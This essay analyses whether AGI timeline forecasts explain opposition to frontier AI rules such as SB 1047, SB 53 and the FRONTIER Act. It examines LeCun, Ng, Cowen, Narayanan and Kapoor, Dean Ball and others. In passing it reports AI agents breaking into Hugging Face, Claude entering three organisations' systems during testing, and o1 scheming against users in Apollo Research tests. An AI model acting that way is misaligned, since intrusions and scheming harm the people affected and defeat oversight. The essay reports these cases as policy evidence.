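The table sorts LeCun's main statements by the reasons he gave. Press accounts are selective, so a dash is only weak evidence that he didn't give that reason.

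| Occasion | Timing he gave | Distance | Low risk or safe design | Open models or capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, Paris | Many years | Nobody has invented it | If it isn't safe, people won't build it | Licensing would quash open rivals |
| October 2023, Financial Times and X | None | Nothing learns as well as a cat | — | Leading companies want capture |
| September 2024, SB 1047 | A decade or so (said in October) | Next steps are harder than supporters think | — | — |
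| July 2025, with Thompson | Five years at least to a "good path" | Rat or cat level comes first, which leaves time | Chatbot risk is tiny; guardrails come built in | Diverse assistants need open models |
| November 2025, reply to Murphy | None | — | — | Anthropic wants capture |
| September 2026, Sciences Po | Not within three years | Only superhuman AI would bring such dangers | Mass cyberattacks and bioterrorism by AI are unrealistic for now | Limits on open models are market capture |
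| October 2026, Fortune | None | — | Incidents are preventable | Capture is a bigger worry than extinction |
| October 2026, Seoul | None | Today's AI is not clever enough | Standards would make it safer than jets | — |

LeCun kept citing AGI's distance as a reason to oppose regulation. He did so in 2023, before he put any numbers on his forecast, and again in September 2026, long after. He didn't adopt the regulatory capture argument to replace a failing one, since he was accusing companies of wanting to lock out competitors more than a year before anyone could have said that his forecast had moved. He also kept making that accusation after he left Meta, whose open models it protected, so his old salary can't be the whole explanation.

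In 2023 LeCun argued that human-level AI was distant mostly because it had not been invented, and in 2026 mostly because language models are the wrong kind of machine to become it. He had held the second view for years, but he now relies on it more, perhaps because "it hasn't been invented" is less convincing to an audience that has watched AI agents break into a company. His changing use of the jet analogy suggests that he also gives safe design more attention than he did.

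### Two readings

One reading is that the timeline never mattered to LeCun's view of frontier rules. His greatest fear is that a handful of companies will own the AI assistants through which everyone gets information. Earlier AGI would make that worse because the companies would own something more powerful, so bringing the date forward gives him no reason to accept licensing and perhaps a reason to resist it harder. In terms of the decision model, he thinks such rules would do great harm and address a very small danger, so no plausible date would change his conclusion. His preference for regulating uses of AI instead of the technology doesn't depend on the date either.

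LeCun keeps citing his timeline as a reason to oppose rules, even when he could have relied on the regulatory capture argument alone. His public answer to the supporters of SB 1047 was about how slowly the field would progress. At Sciences Po, Alliancy reports, he said that only an AI superior to humans could cause the dangers Amodei describes, and that language models were nowhere near it. Both claims are premises of the timeline argument. If he means them, his opposition to rules on today's models rests at least partly on his belief that superhuman AI is far off.

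On the other reading, LeCun does mean it, and nothing since GPT-4 has undermined his premise that language models will not lead to human-level AI. In practice, frontier rules apply mostly to language models and their relatives, but his dates depend on a different kind of system. He thinks human-level AI could come within a decade or two if JEPA or a similar design works, and that language models will not take its place if it doesn't. METR's report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models would therefore be evidence only of progress on an approach he considers a dead end. Someone who reasons like this can go from "many years" to "a decade or so" without needing to change his mind about SB 1047.

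This reading is coherent and makes his record more consistent than his critics allow. But it depends on the claim that only superhuman AI is dangerous, and LeCun has made a concession that comes close to contradicting that claim. In New Delhi he said that language models seem to do more than retrieve information when they generate code, and perhaps in some mathematics. In Seoul he made the same exception for mathematics and software development. Cyberattacks consist largely of software work, so the exception covers one of the two catastrophes that SB 1047's supporters named.

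LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face break-in doesn't remove the difficulty. He says that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked of them, that the sandboxes leaked, and that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, that is evidence against the idea that the agents had turned on their makers, but governments usually impose safety duties on industries in such conditions. SB 1047's security and shutdown duties were of that kind. He could still reply that these duties would favour the largest firms, but that objection is again about regulatory capture and doesn't depend on the kind of model.

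LeCun's own company is building world models. If these lead to human-level AI, the people to regulate in advance are their developers, and Alliancy's article ends by remarking that his systems are the ones that should worry us. LeCun replies that the systems will have guardrails, and that engineers will have time to get these right because machines as smart as a rat or a cat will come first.

Each reading probably explains part of his view. He objected to licensing and to limits on open models because of who would gain from them, and he has never linked those objections to a date. When he opposed SB 1047, he warned that it would damage Californian industry but also argued that progress was slow, so his timeline may partly explain his opposition to that bill.

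The readings lead to different predictions. If his premise is about the kind of machine, he should become more open to rules on developers as JEPA-style systems approach cat-level ability, a marker he has used since 2023. If the date never mattered, he will object to those rules too, and he will have more to lose from them than he did at Meta. He has never said which rule, if any, he would accept at that point.

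## Arguments against frontier rules that do not depend on the date

LeCun gave his forecast alongside complaints about who would gain from frontier rules. Many other opponents rarely mention a date and argue instead about who should be responsible for misuse, about competition and China, or about how little anyone can foresee. If one of these arguments is good enough on its own, a person can bring their AGI forecast forward by twenty years and still consistently oppose the rules.

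An argument against frontier rules can depend on when AGI arrives without mentioning it. One test is whether its premises would still hold if AGI came in 2030 instead of 2060.

### Regulate uses, not models

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and the online-learning company Coursera, campaigned against SB 1047. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can be used in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, and people would lose dialysis machines as well as bombs. He concluded that governments should regulate applications, meaning products built for a particular purpose, and not the underlying technology.

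Jeremy Howard, chief executive of the research lab Answer.AI, made a similar case in writing to the legislators behind the bill. His *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* likened a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose developer can't stop people from doing harm with it. He thought that if the law held developers liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make such tools. He wanted lawmakers to regulate AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

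The motor comparison works best when someone has to do a lot of work between the technology and the harm. A motor does no harm until an engineer builds a bomb around it, and a chatbot that drafts letters is much the same. But an AI agent that can break into a company's network on request needs almost no further engineering, which leaves no separate application for a regulator to inspect. Keith Porcaro of Duke Law prefers to compare advanced AI to dynamite blasting, according to *Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers Not to Buy Big Tech's Anti-Regulation Pitch* (Hendrix, 2026). The law calls blasting "ultrahazardous" and holds those who do it liable for the damage however careful they were. That is stricter than SB 1047, which required only reasonable care.

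The date does matter to Ng's argument, because whether his motor comparison fits depends on how much a model can do unaided. AGI could do most of the intellectual work of turning a request into a result, so the sooner it arrives, the sooner the comparison stops fitting.

Ng also relied on the fact that nobody knows how to make a model that people can't misuse. Users find prompts that get past the safety training of closed models, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove that training with a little further training. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished a two-year leave at OpenAI, accepted this and drew the opposite conclusion. In a comment under his post *In Support of SB 1047*, he imagined a developer whose tests show that its model could help anyone start a pandemic. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests and then publishes its parameters.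 A second person removes the refusals with a day's computing, and a third uses the result to kill ten million people. Only the third person meant to kill, but Aaronson thought the other two were guilty of something like reckless endangerment. He wants fear of liability to stop developers from publishing such models.

Another commenter, Nick Moran, objected that SB 1047 went far beyond such cases. Developers would have had to guard against versions of their model that other people combined with software that didn't exist yet, however much those people spent. He couldn't see how anyone could test for that, even in principle. This is a fair complaint about the drafting, although a duty of reasonable care doesn't require a developer to foresee everything.

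Rules on applications would also not have covered the most prominent incidents of 2026, which, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, arose from companies' internal use of models, not from public releases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations during internal testing. A law on AI in hospitals or courts would not have applied to either company. Legislators could regulate internal testing as a "use", but that would impose a duty on frontier developers, which Ng and Howard wanted to avoid.

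Ng still expects AGI to take a long time. In December 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it ‘Limited’* reported that he considered it a distant possibility. The next month, Ng (2026) called AGI a term of hype in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* and proposed a new version of the Turing test to check claims that someone had built it. According to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, he said in late February that AGI was decades away and defined it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive.

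If "decades" means at least two, he expects AGI no earlier than about 2046. The three statements cover only about three months, so they can't show whether his forecast has changed since SB 1047. Because he still accepts the first premise of the timeline argument, his continued opposition is no evidence of what he would think if he rejected that premise.

Ng does seem to assume that AGI is distant. After the veto, he wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) that regulation should follow science, and he accused some people of using science-fiction stories about dangerous superintelligence to advance their agendas. That accusation would be much harder to make if he expected AGI in 2030.

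### Capture and open-weight models

Ng has also accused the large companies of regulatory capture. According to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), a short summary that appears to be machine-written, he said in an August interview that a few large labs were spreading fear to get rules that favour them. The AI Corner, describing what seems to be the same interview, refers to a "manufactured panic" around regulation. LeCun has made the same accusation since 2023.

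Howard explained in his submission that fees, audits and lawyers are a heavier burden for a startup than for a large corporation, and that many open-source developers have no legal department. He added that nearly all academic AI research, including safety research, depends on open-source software, and that if a few companies controlled AI, they would become single points of failure. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies signed a letter in July 2026 that made the same point about open-weight models. They argued that outsiders can examine an open model and repair its flaws, while closed models can fail in ways that nobody outside can detect.

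Supporters of frontier rules reply that thresholds protect small developers. Aaronson wrote that the whole purpose of SB 1047's $100 million threshold was to cover companies such as Google and Meta and leave startups alone. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. Seth Finkelstein, one of Aaronson's commenters, answered that a small company could still spend a fortune on lawyers and expert witnesses to prove that a law didn't cover it. But a company that has spent $5 million on computing can prove it with invoices, so this worry mainly concerns companies near the threshold.

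Thresholds do less to settle the dispute over open-weight models, because the largest of these may cost enough to fall under the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no bill can both deal with catastrophic risks and guarantee everyone the right to publish any open model, whatever the government learns about it. Because a catastrophe might come from an open model, someone who rejects every bill that could ever let officials restrict one has in effect rejected frontier rules, however high the thresholds.

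The claim about motives is weaker than the claim about costs, because most of the largest companies have not acted as though frontier rules would benefit them. Meta, OpenAI and nearly the whole venture-capital industry opposed SB 1047, according to Aaronson. Microsoft organised the 2026 open-weights letter, Amazon and Nvidia signed it, and OpenAI signed later.

Anthropic fits the accusation better. It gave SB 1047 measured support and didn't sign the letter. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But he did call for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of another developer's model. That might make the world safer, and it would certainly protect Anthropic's business.

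Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, points out that AI companies discourage their employees from talking publicly about extinction, and that the most worried employees often resign so that they can. A company running a scare campaign would presumably encourage them to talk. This is good evidence that the employees' fears are sincere, but weaker evidence about the companies' lobbying, since a company can benefit from a rule that its staff sincerely support. Rules can also lead to regulatory capture by entrenching large companies, even if nobody intended it.

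A shorter forecast can strengthen this argument. In the earlier decision model, a rule was worth having if p·d·r·L > C, and the cost C didn't depend on AGI. Someone who worries about capture may think that part of it does, because control over AGI is worth far more than control over chatbots. Let c be the ordinary cost of the rule, and k the extra harm if AGI arrives while the rule is keeping the technology in a few hands. The cost is then c + p·k, and the person should favour the rule if

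p·(d·r·L − k) > c

With the same invented figures, d·r·L is 20 and c is 5. If k is 5, the person should accept the rule once p passes 1/3, instead of 1/4. If k is 30, d·r·L − k is negative, so no p is high enough to justify accepting the rule. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.4 then moves the balance from −5.5 to −9, so the person should oppose the rule more strongly after shortening their forecast.

That would be consistent, but k needs defending. It measures only the concentration that the rule itself adds. Training a frontier model already costs so much that few companies can do it, so a rule that applies only to them may not add much.

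David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, thinks the government is the bigger threat, and that more powerful AI is a reason to fear regulators more. He predicted on a podcast released on 7 November that Democrats would create a federal department to approve frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). He expected its officials to use their approval to suppress what they considered disinformation, and said the result would be a censorship and surveillance state "turbocharged by superintelligence".

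His argument applies to powers to approve or block models, and much less to a duty to publish a safety plan. Governments can also block models without such a law. In June, a Commerce Department directive barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The company couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, after what it says was about 90 minutes' warning. Sacks defended the directive on the administration's behalf the next day. A law that required written findings and allowed companies to appeal would restrain officials more than that directive did.

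### Nobody can foresee enough

On the day Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the blog Strange Loop Canon published a clear version of the argument from ignorance. The post listed three dangers the bill had targeted at one time or another: a self-improving superintelligence, an AI agent that causes mass destruction, and a person who uses AI to attack others. The author saw no evidence for the first two. On whether AI would reach AGI soon, the author wrote, "I don't know. Nobody does."

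The author argued that legislators should regulate before any harm has happened only if they have both a forecast of what larger models will do, as rigorous as those in climate science, and reason to think that developers are hiding serious dangers, as cigarette companies did. Otherwise, governments should target misuse, study the technology and restrict as little as possible.

People who make the timeline argument also say that early rules are badly designed, but they would wait until AGI is closer and legislators know more. Under the argument from ignorance, legislators may not know enough even the year before AGI arrives. Newsom didn't go that far when he vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he objected to the bill's focus on the largest models, because smaller ones might become just as dangerous, but agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

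The economist Tyler Cowen made a broader version of the argument in March 2023, when he opposed a pause in AI development on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He wrote that nobody could have predicted the effects of the printing press when it was new, and that people facing AI are in the same position. He thought people should be agnostic about any detailed scenario, including extinction. In April 2025 he tried OpenAI's o3 and declared it AGI.

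Without a dated forecast from before o3, this doesn't show how far Cowen's forecast moved. But once he thought AGI had arrived, he could no longer oppose rules on the grounds that AGI was far away, and he still opposed them in 2026. In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, Cowen (2026) accepted that governments were tempted to put brakes on AI development but warned that America's enemies wouldn't do so. That summer, when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much," which is a prediction and doesn't give anyone a reason to oppose a law.

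Cowen is not agnostic about every effect of AI. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a keynote in which he estimated that human bottlenecks would keep AI from raising annual economic growth beyond about 2.5%, from about 2%. After twenty years, the economy would be only about 10% larger than without the increase. He can reasonably say that economists understand growth better than they understand extinction. But then some consequences of AI are foreseeable, and the dispute is about which ones are foreseeable enough to regulate.

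Cowen has also challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that such people had given him mostly bullish advice, such as to buy Nvidia shares, and that it had paid off well. They therefore showed some foresight, although it is easier to predict that AI will be powerful than that it will be catastrophic. Markets are a poor test of whether AI will be catastrophic, since nobody could collect on a bet after human extinction.

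A more direct reply to the argument from ignorance is that if nobody knows what larger models will do, nobody knows whether they will be safe. Ignorance is also a good reason to adopt rules that produce information, such as requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Strange Loop Canon called for governments to test AI models and understand them better, which would be easier if developers had to tell them more.

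Aaronson wrote that people who think it ridiculous that current models could cause serious harm should not object to liability, because it has no real consequences until such harm occurs. A commenter called Neil gave a good answer. SB 1047 would have required companies to file safety plans in advance, and courts would have used those plans to decide what counted as reasonable. The safest legal strategy would have been to copy everyone else's plan. If that plan was wrong, every company would fail in the same way, and most would probably escape liability. A law can in this way lock in the limited knowledge legislators had when they wrote it. Regular revisions after each serious incident would help, though lawyers would still advise companies to revise their plans in the same direction.

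An earlier AGI date makes good foresight less likely, because legislators have less time to study each generation of models before the next. It also makes waiting a worse plan, because the danger may arrive before the knowledge does. Some of the missing evidence has already turned up. Strange Loop Canon said in 2024 that models were very far from being able to carry out a devastating hack by themselves. Agents did carry out the Hugging Face break-in, though it was not devastating.

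### Cost, enforcement and China

James Pethokoukis wrote in his newsletter, *Faster, Please!*, in July 2026 that AGI and superintelligence could happen "sooner rather than later" and that people should be thinking hard about the consequences now. In the same issue, *FP! Week In Review #41*, he dismissed *AI 2040*, a follow-up to *AI 2027* whose preferred plan is a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040.

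Pethokoukis objected mainly to the scenario's economics, in which real growth is 50% in 2032 and averages 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. If the economy doubled every year from 2033 to 2037, it would be 48 times its 2031 size. He thinks real-world constraints, including a fierce public backlash, rule this out. He suggested that if the scenario depends on an absurd premise, perhaps readers should treat all of it as absurd.

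Cowen may be right about the growth figures, but that isn't much of a reason to reject the deal, which could delay superintelligence whether growth was 50% or 3%. Slower growth would also make a delay cheaper. If his half a percentage point is right and a pause postpones it for five years, output would end up about 2.5% lower than without the pause. That is a lot of money, and Cowen regards AI as the main hope of avoiding a fiscal crisis, but it is far less than the loss of a 48-fold expansion. A skeptic who dismisses the scenario because growth will be modest has to assume the same modest growth when estimating the cost of a delay.

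Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, gave other reasons to expect little regulation: AI's potential benefits, political polarisation, the Trump administration's inability to manage a major governance effort, and competition with China. Most of these are reasons to think that strict rules won't happen, and he conceded that the warnings from chief executives and the Hugging Face hack might still cause a slowdown.

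He then suggested that AGI forecasts on the prediction sites Metaculus and Kalshi may have kept moving later, despite news of rapid progress, because forecasters already expected governments or companies to slow development. If so, the distant dates partly depend on frontier rules being adopted. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 because they expect strict regulation can't then use that date to argue that regulation is unnecessary.

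Rivalry with China counts against some rules. If half the risk comes from developers whom American law can't reach, a rule that would have removed 20% of the risk removes only 10%. With the earlier figures, the p at which a person should accept the rule rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so the date still matters. An earlier date may also make losing the race worse, for much the same reason that it makes capture worse.

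Transformer answered in late July that as long as nobody has solved alignment and control, "winning the race" only means being the first to risk disaster. It expected China to face the same incentives and tighten its own rules. Anyone who doubts that forecast will still worry about a rival that doesn't slow down. But rivalry matters much less for rules that barely delay anyone, such as a requirement to publish a safety plan, which a company can meet while still training its next model on schedule.

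At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on frontier training runs. Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, replied that enforcing a pause would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Hodak also said that today's models already count as AGI, so his objection can't depend on AGI being far away.

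Hendrycks's pause would cover only the biggest training runs. It would exempt narrow systems such as the protein model AlphaFold, and companies could keep selling access to their existing models. The biggest runs need huge data centres, which are few enough that inspectors could watch them without watching everybody. Hodak's claim therefore looks exaggerated for the first years of a pause. It becomes more plausible later, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so inspectors would have to monitor more and more people. This is a serious problem for Hendrycks because he wants the pause to be indefinite.

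If AGI is close, it will probably come from one of a few enormous training runs, which are the easiest kind to police, whereas many more people may be able to build it if it is forty years away. An earlier date therefore weakens Hodak's argument, though the argument never applied to audits or transparency laws.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately left AGI's date out of their case. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, and does not treat it as a separate species. A month later they argued that treating AGI as a milestone was "seductive but misguided" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They see no level of ability at which AI's effects suddenly arrive, because companies must first build products and reorganise their work, and regulators must adapt too. If there is no such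 threshold, the year AI reaches it can't matter to policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn readers against reacting to each new model. Interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers who had come to agree with them because of GPT-5 that they might not have understood their view. They thought one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is going.

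Their case does include a claim about timing. In slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and that preparation for catastrophic risks is on track. Their joint article with the *AI 2027* forecasters (Kapoor, 2025) gives firmer dates. According to its abstract, both groups expected AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks, and to remain unsuitable where reliability is critical, through at least 2029.

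In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI really is normal. He accepted the theory's argument about jobs but not the one about safety, because AI systems develop dangerous abilities that even their makers don't predict. He thought this justified "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replied that their arguments about jobs and about misuse are separate. The labour argument depends on slow adoption, but attackers can misuse AI before it is widely adopted because they have no organisation to restructure. The risk of misuse therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. This concession means that slow economic change is no reason to be relaxed about cyberattacks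 or biological weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience (strengthening society's defences so that attacks do less damage) over nonproliferation (keeping dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands). Nonproliferation has partly worked for nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The two see no comparable obstacle for AI. The core techniques are public, and they estimate that adversaries can match the best models within months. To enforce nonproliferation, governments would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, and then extend these controls to each new technology.

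They call an intervention more extraordinary if it is based on anticipated harms, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By these criteria SB 53, which makes developers publish their plans, is quite ordinary. The June directive against Anthropic's models is much more extraordinary, because officials acted without new legislation and against the company that made the tool. A suspension order under the FRONTIER Act would fall in between, because Congress would have granted the power and courts could review its use.

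They do not oppose all frontier rules. They think voluntary tests before release could help if done well, by giving defenders more time to prepare. With the *AI 2027* forecasters, they also supported independent audits and transparency about safety measures. Their limit is at least 2 on the strictness scale used earlier.

Delaying attackers by a few months can matter more than the skeptics suggest. A software company that learns about a flaw three months before attackers do can repair it, and in that case a rule that delays attackers is part of resilience. Nobody can strengthen every defence at once, so resilience also works best against dangers that people can name in advance, which is Thompson's point about unpredictable abilities.

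An earlier date makes little difference to their case against nonproliferation. If rivals catch up within months, they will do so whether the frontier reaches AGI in 2030 or 2060. But an earlier date does weaken the optimistic half of their case, because building defences takes years. They warn that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience may be forced into more onerous and less effective measures. At DealBook, Hendrycks gave a similar account of why he changed his mind. He used to favour narrow technical rules, but companies blocked them for years, and he now wants something blunter.

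Narayanan and Kapoor show no retreat in their latest essays. In *At a glance*, they list a June 2026 essay on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't", and one from August, based on two case studies, on why AI agents can't yet do open-ended research. They also list a 2024 essay arguing that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. On that view, nobody can supply the p and d of the decision model, so a shorter forecast would give Narayanan and Kapoor nothing to recalculate.

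### Objections to any rule at all

Aaronson considered SB 1047 so mild that he could make sense of the technology industry's hostility to it in only one way. He thought opponents hardly cared about the bill's contents but feared that once legislators took AI catastrophes seriously in one law, they would go on to kill the whole industry. He observed that this argument would count against any AI regulation. He concluded that people who rely on it must either deny that building humanlike intelligence is risky or oppose government intervention even when the fate of the planet is at stake.

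A useful question for critics is which rules their objections would allow. Ng's motor comparison allows rules on medical AI, the capture argument allows duties that apply only to the richest companies, and the argument from ignorance allows rules that produce information. Someone who makes one of these arguments but rejects the rule it allows probably opposes that rule mainly for another reason.

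Aaronson's two alternatives are too stark. A person can think that SB 1047 would have made licensing somewhat more likely, count that risk against the bill, and still accept it if its benefits were large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor make a limited slippery-slope argument when they ask people who want extraordinary measures where they would stop. One of Aaronson's commenters, Ilay, compared the bill to regulating the first car makers before anyone had died in a car accident, and thought that rules might make sense once people knew more about the harm. He was waiting for evidence of harm, which could come decades before AGI or not at all.

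A shorter forecast might weaken the case for mild rules. Aaronson thought laws like SB 1047 would matter most if AI's dangers grew gradually, giving governments time to respond step by step. If the dangers came suddenly, he wrote, the bill would be tissue paper in front of a tank. In the decision model, r, the share of the risk that a rule removes, would then fall as p rises. If p doubles and r halves, the expected benefit is unchanged. So a skeptic who now expects AGI within three years could still reject SB 1047 as too weak to help, though consistency might push them towards a stricter rule.

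| Argument | Holder | Effect of an earlier AGI date |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses, not models | Ng, Howard | Weakens it, because a more capable model needs less building before it can do harm |
| Rules favour large companies and choke open research | Howard, Ng, LeCun | Strengthens it for people who fear concentrated power more than the catastrophes a rule would prevent; otherwise weakens it |
| Approval powers lead to censorship | Sacks | Strengthens it, because officials would control something more powerful |
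| Nobody can foresee enough to write good rules | Strange Loop Canon's author, Cowen in 2023 | Strengthens the claim of ignorance but weakens the case for waiting |
| Rivals won't slow down | Cowen in 2026, Pethokoukis | Makes losing the race costlier, but also raises the expected benefit of a rule; matters little for rules that cause no delay |
| The economics of a negotiated slowdown are absurd | Pethokoukis | Leaves it alone, since his objection is to the growth figures |
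| A training ban needs mass surveillance | Hodak | Weakens it, because a few huge training runs are easier to police |
| AI is a normal technology, so build resilience | Narayanan and Kapoor | Leaves the case against nonproliferation mostly alone, but gives defenders less time |
| Any rule will lead to worse ones | Industry opponents of SB 1047, as Aaronson interprets them | Little direct effect, unless alarm about AGI makes stricter laws more likely to follow |

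## People whose policy views or forecasts moved differently

We can learn little from people who now expect AGI sooner but still oppose frontier AI rules unless we compare them with people who reacted differently. Some people changed their policy views after new evidence of how fast AI was improving. Others changed theirs after an accident, or after legislators rewrote a bill, while their forecasts stayed the same. One prominent forecaster moved his dates back and then forward again, with no visible effect on what he wanted governments to do.

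### Dean Ball

Among opponents of SB 1047, the policy writer Dean Ball has left the clearest record of changing his mind. He was the main staff author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI.

Ball attacked the bill in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in February 2024, the week it appeared. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, he objected mainly to the first draft's requirement that developers, before training a large model, either rule out that it could help cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage, or work under close state supervision. Ball thought nobody could honestly rule that out. He got GPT-4 to write an email asking a wastewater plant's staff to reset their passwords, which a hacker could have used for phishing. He added that Apple couldn't guarantee that a MacBook it hadn't built yet would never cause harm either. He also noted that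 the draft covered any model that performed as well as a very large one, so it would have applied to startups however little they spent on computing.

None of this depends on when AGI arrives. Ball came closer to the timeline argument that April, in an email that the economist Tyler Cowen published on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). Ball called the bill's references to models that commit crimes on their own, or escape from data centres, "the stuff of science fiction". That is a claim about what AI would be able to do in the period the law covered, and it looks wrong in hindsight.

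His opposition softened as legislators amended the bill. In a September 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that by the end he could see a plausible case for SB 1047 and was only "moderately opposed". He still thought its liability provisions were premature, disliked the threshold based on training compute, and was less sure than the bill's supporters about what the catastrophic risks were.

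Within about a month of the final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Ball used it a little and concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematical reasoning, was well within sight. He told interviewer Rob Wiblin that this changed things significantly, though he later decided he had been slightly too optimistic about the method.

An essay Ball wrote at the time supports this account. In *Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional in December 2024, he predicted that AI would progress faster over the next 18 to 24 months than it had over the previous 18 to 24. He also discussed tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, showing that o1 schemed against its users more often than other models when researchers gave it a conflicting goal. Ball pointed out that the tests were contrived and said he trusted the companies to muddle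 through, but he favoured transparency laws so that outsiders could see more.

By 2025 he expected general superintelligence in five to ten years, "maybe a little bit longer", and put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. The interview and the essay show the direction of his shift, but its size is unknown because no dated AGI forecast of his from before o1 has turned up.

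The change in his policy view is easier to document but harder to interpret. He opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53, which asks much less of developers. Soon after SB 1047 was vetoed, he told the Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was a "pretty smart" idea that had come out of the bill. He and Daniel Kokotajlo also proposed four transparency and whistleblower requirements, which they explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Someone who had always been willing to accept a transparency law, but nothing stricter, would have acted the same way. Nobody had offered him such a law on its own before o1, so we can't tell whether he would have rejected one.

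Ball attributes the change to o1, to reaching a mutual understanding with the people behind SB 1047, and to some developments unrelated to AI capabilities. In the terms used earlier, the forecast looks like a contributing premise. His OpenAI salary cannot explain his support for SB 53, because he backed the bill nine months before he announced the job.

o1 also gave him a new objection. OpenAI had improved the model's performance without simply making it bigger or using more training compute, and even the small version, o1-mini, advanced the frontier. Ball concluded that laws based on training compute would miss much of the danger. So in the decision model, the same evidence raised p, the chance that dangerous AI would arrive soon, and lowered r, the share of the risk that a compute-based rule would remove.

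In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that frontier laws should cover large AI developers as companies, instead of particular models or their uses. This breaks with Andrew Ng's position that governments should regulate applications. The upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act similarly depend on a company's revenue and AI spending.

### What Ball still rejects

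Ball predicted superintelligence within about a decade, and in the same interview he defended people who call most existing proposals for AI rules "stupid" or "premature". His reason was that nobody yet knows what the thing to be regulated will look like, not that AGI is far away.

Ball's example is continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after training. Developers might achieve it by giving a model an enormous working memory, in which case he thinks the rules could stay much as they are. Or they might find an algorithm that lets the model rewrite its own parameters as it runs, which would pose quite different risks. A law drafted for one case would fit the other badly, and Ball thinks that laws, once passed, steer later decisions in the same direction. He worries most about open-source AI, which he defended early on mainly because he feared that a few companies would hold all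 the power, although in public he talked more about innovation.

He makes an exception for problems that are already well defined. Governments can prepare now for quantum computers that will break today's encryption, because mathematicians know which codes will fail and can write replacements. He puts parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity in this category too.

Wiblin objected that a government that waits until the danger is visible may have no time left to build anything. He compared Ball to a doctor who recommends one treatment to patients but would choose another for himself. Ball agreed that he would bet in financial markets on his own view of the future, but said that 60 or 70% confidence was not enough to recommend laws that bind everyone else.

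That is a serious position, though Ball's own forecast makes it harder to defend. If superintelligence could arrive by 2030, legislators have little time to learn more and still act. California took 19 months to get from the first draft of SB 1047 to a signed SB 53, which was the easier bill to pass. Ball replies that AGI will change government itself, so stretching old institutions to cover it would be a mistake. But he doesn't say how anyone would know when to stop waiting. His reaction to o1 suggests that he judges this by trying the models, which legislators would find hard to plan around.

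By June 2026 he had gone further on some points. According to The Cognitive Revolution's show notes for *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he welcomed the states' experiments, including the transparency provisions shared by SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He also welcomed the spread of independent organisations that verify companies' safety claims, and was interested in a letter from the Federal Trade Commission assuring AI companies that it would not treat a narrow agreement to slow down as a cartel. He warned that companies could disguise anti-competitive moves as safety measures, and accused Anthropic of doing so.

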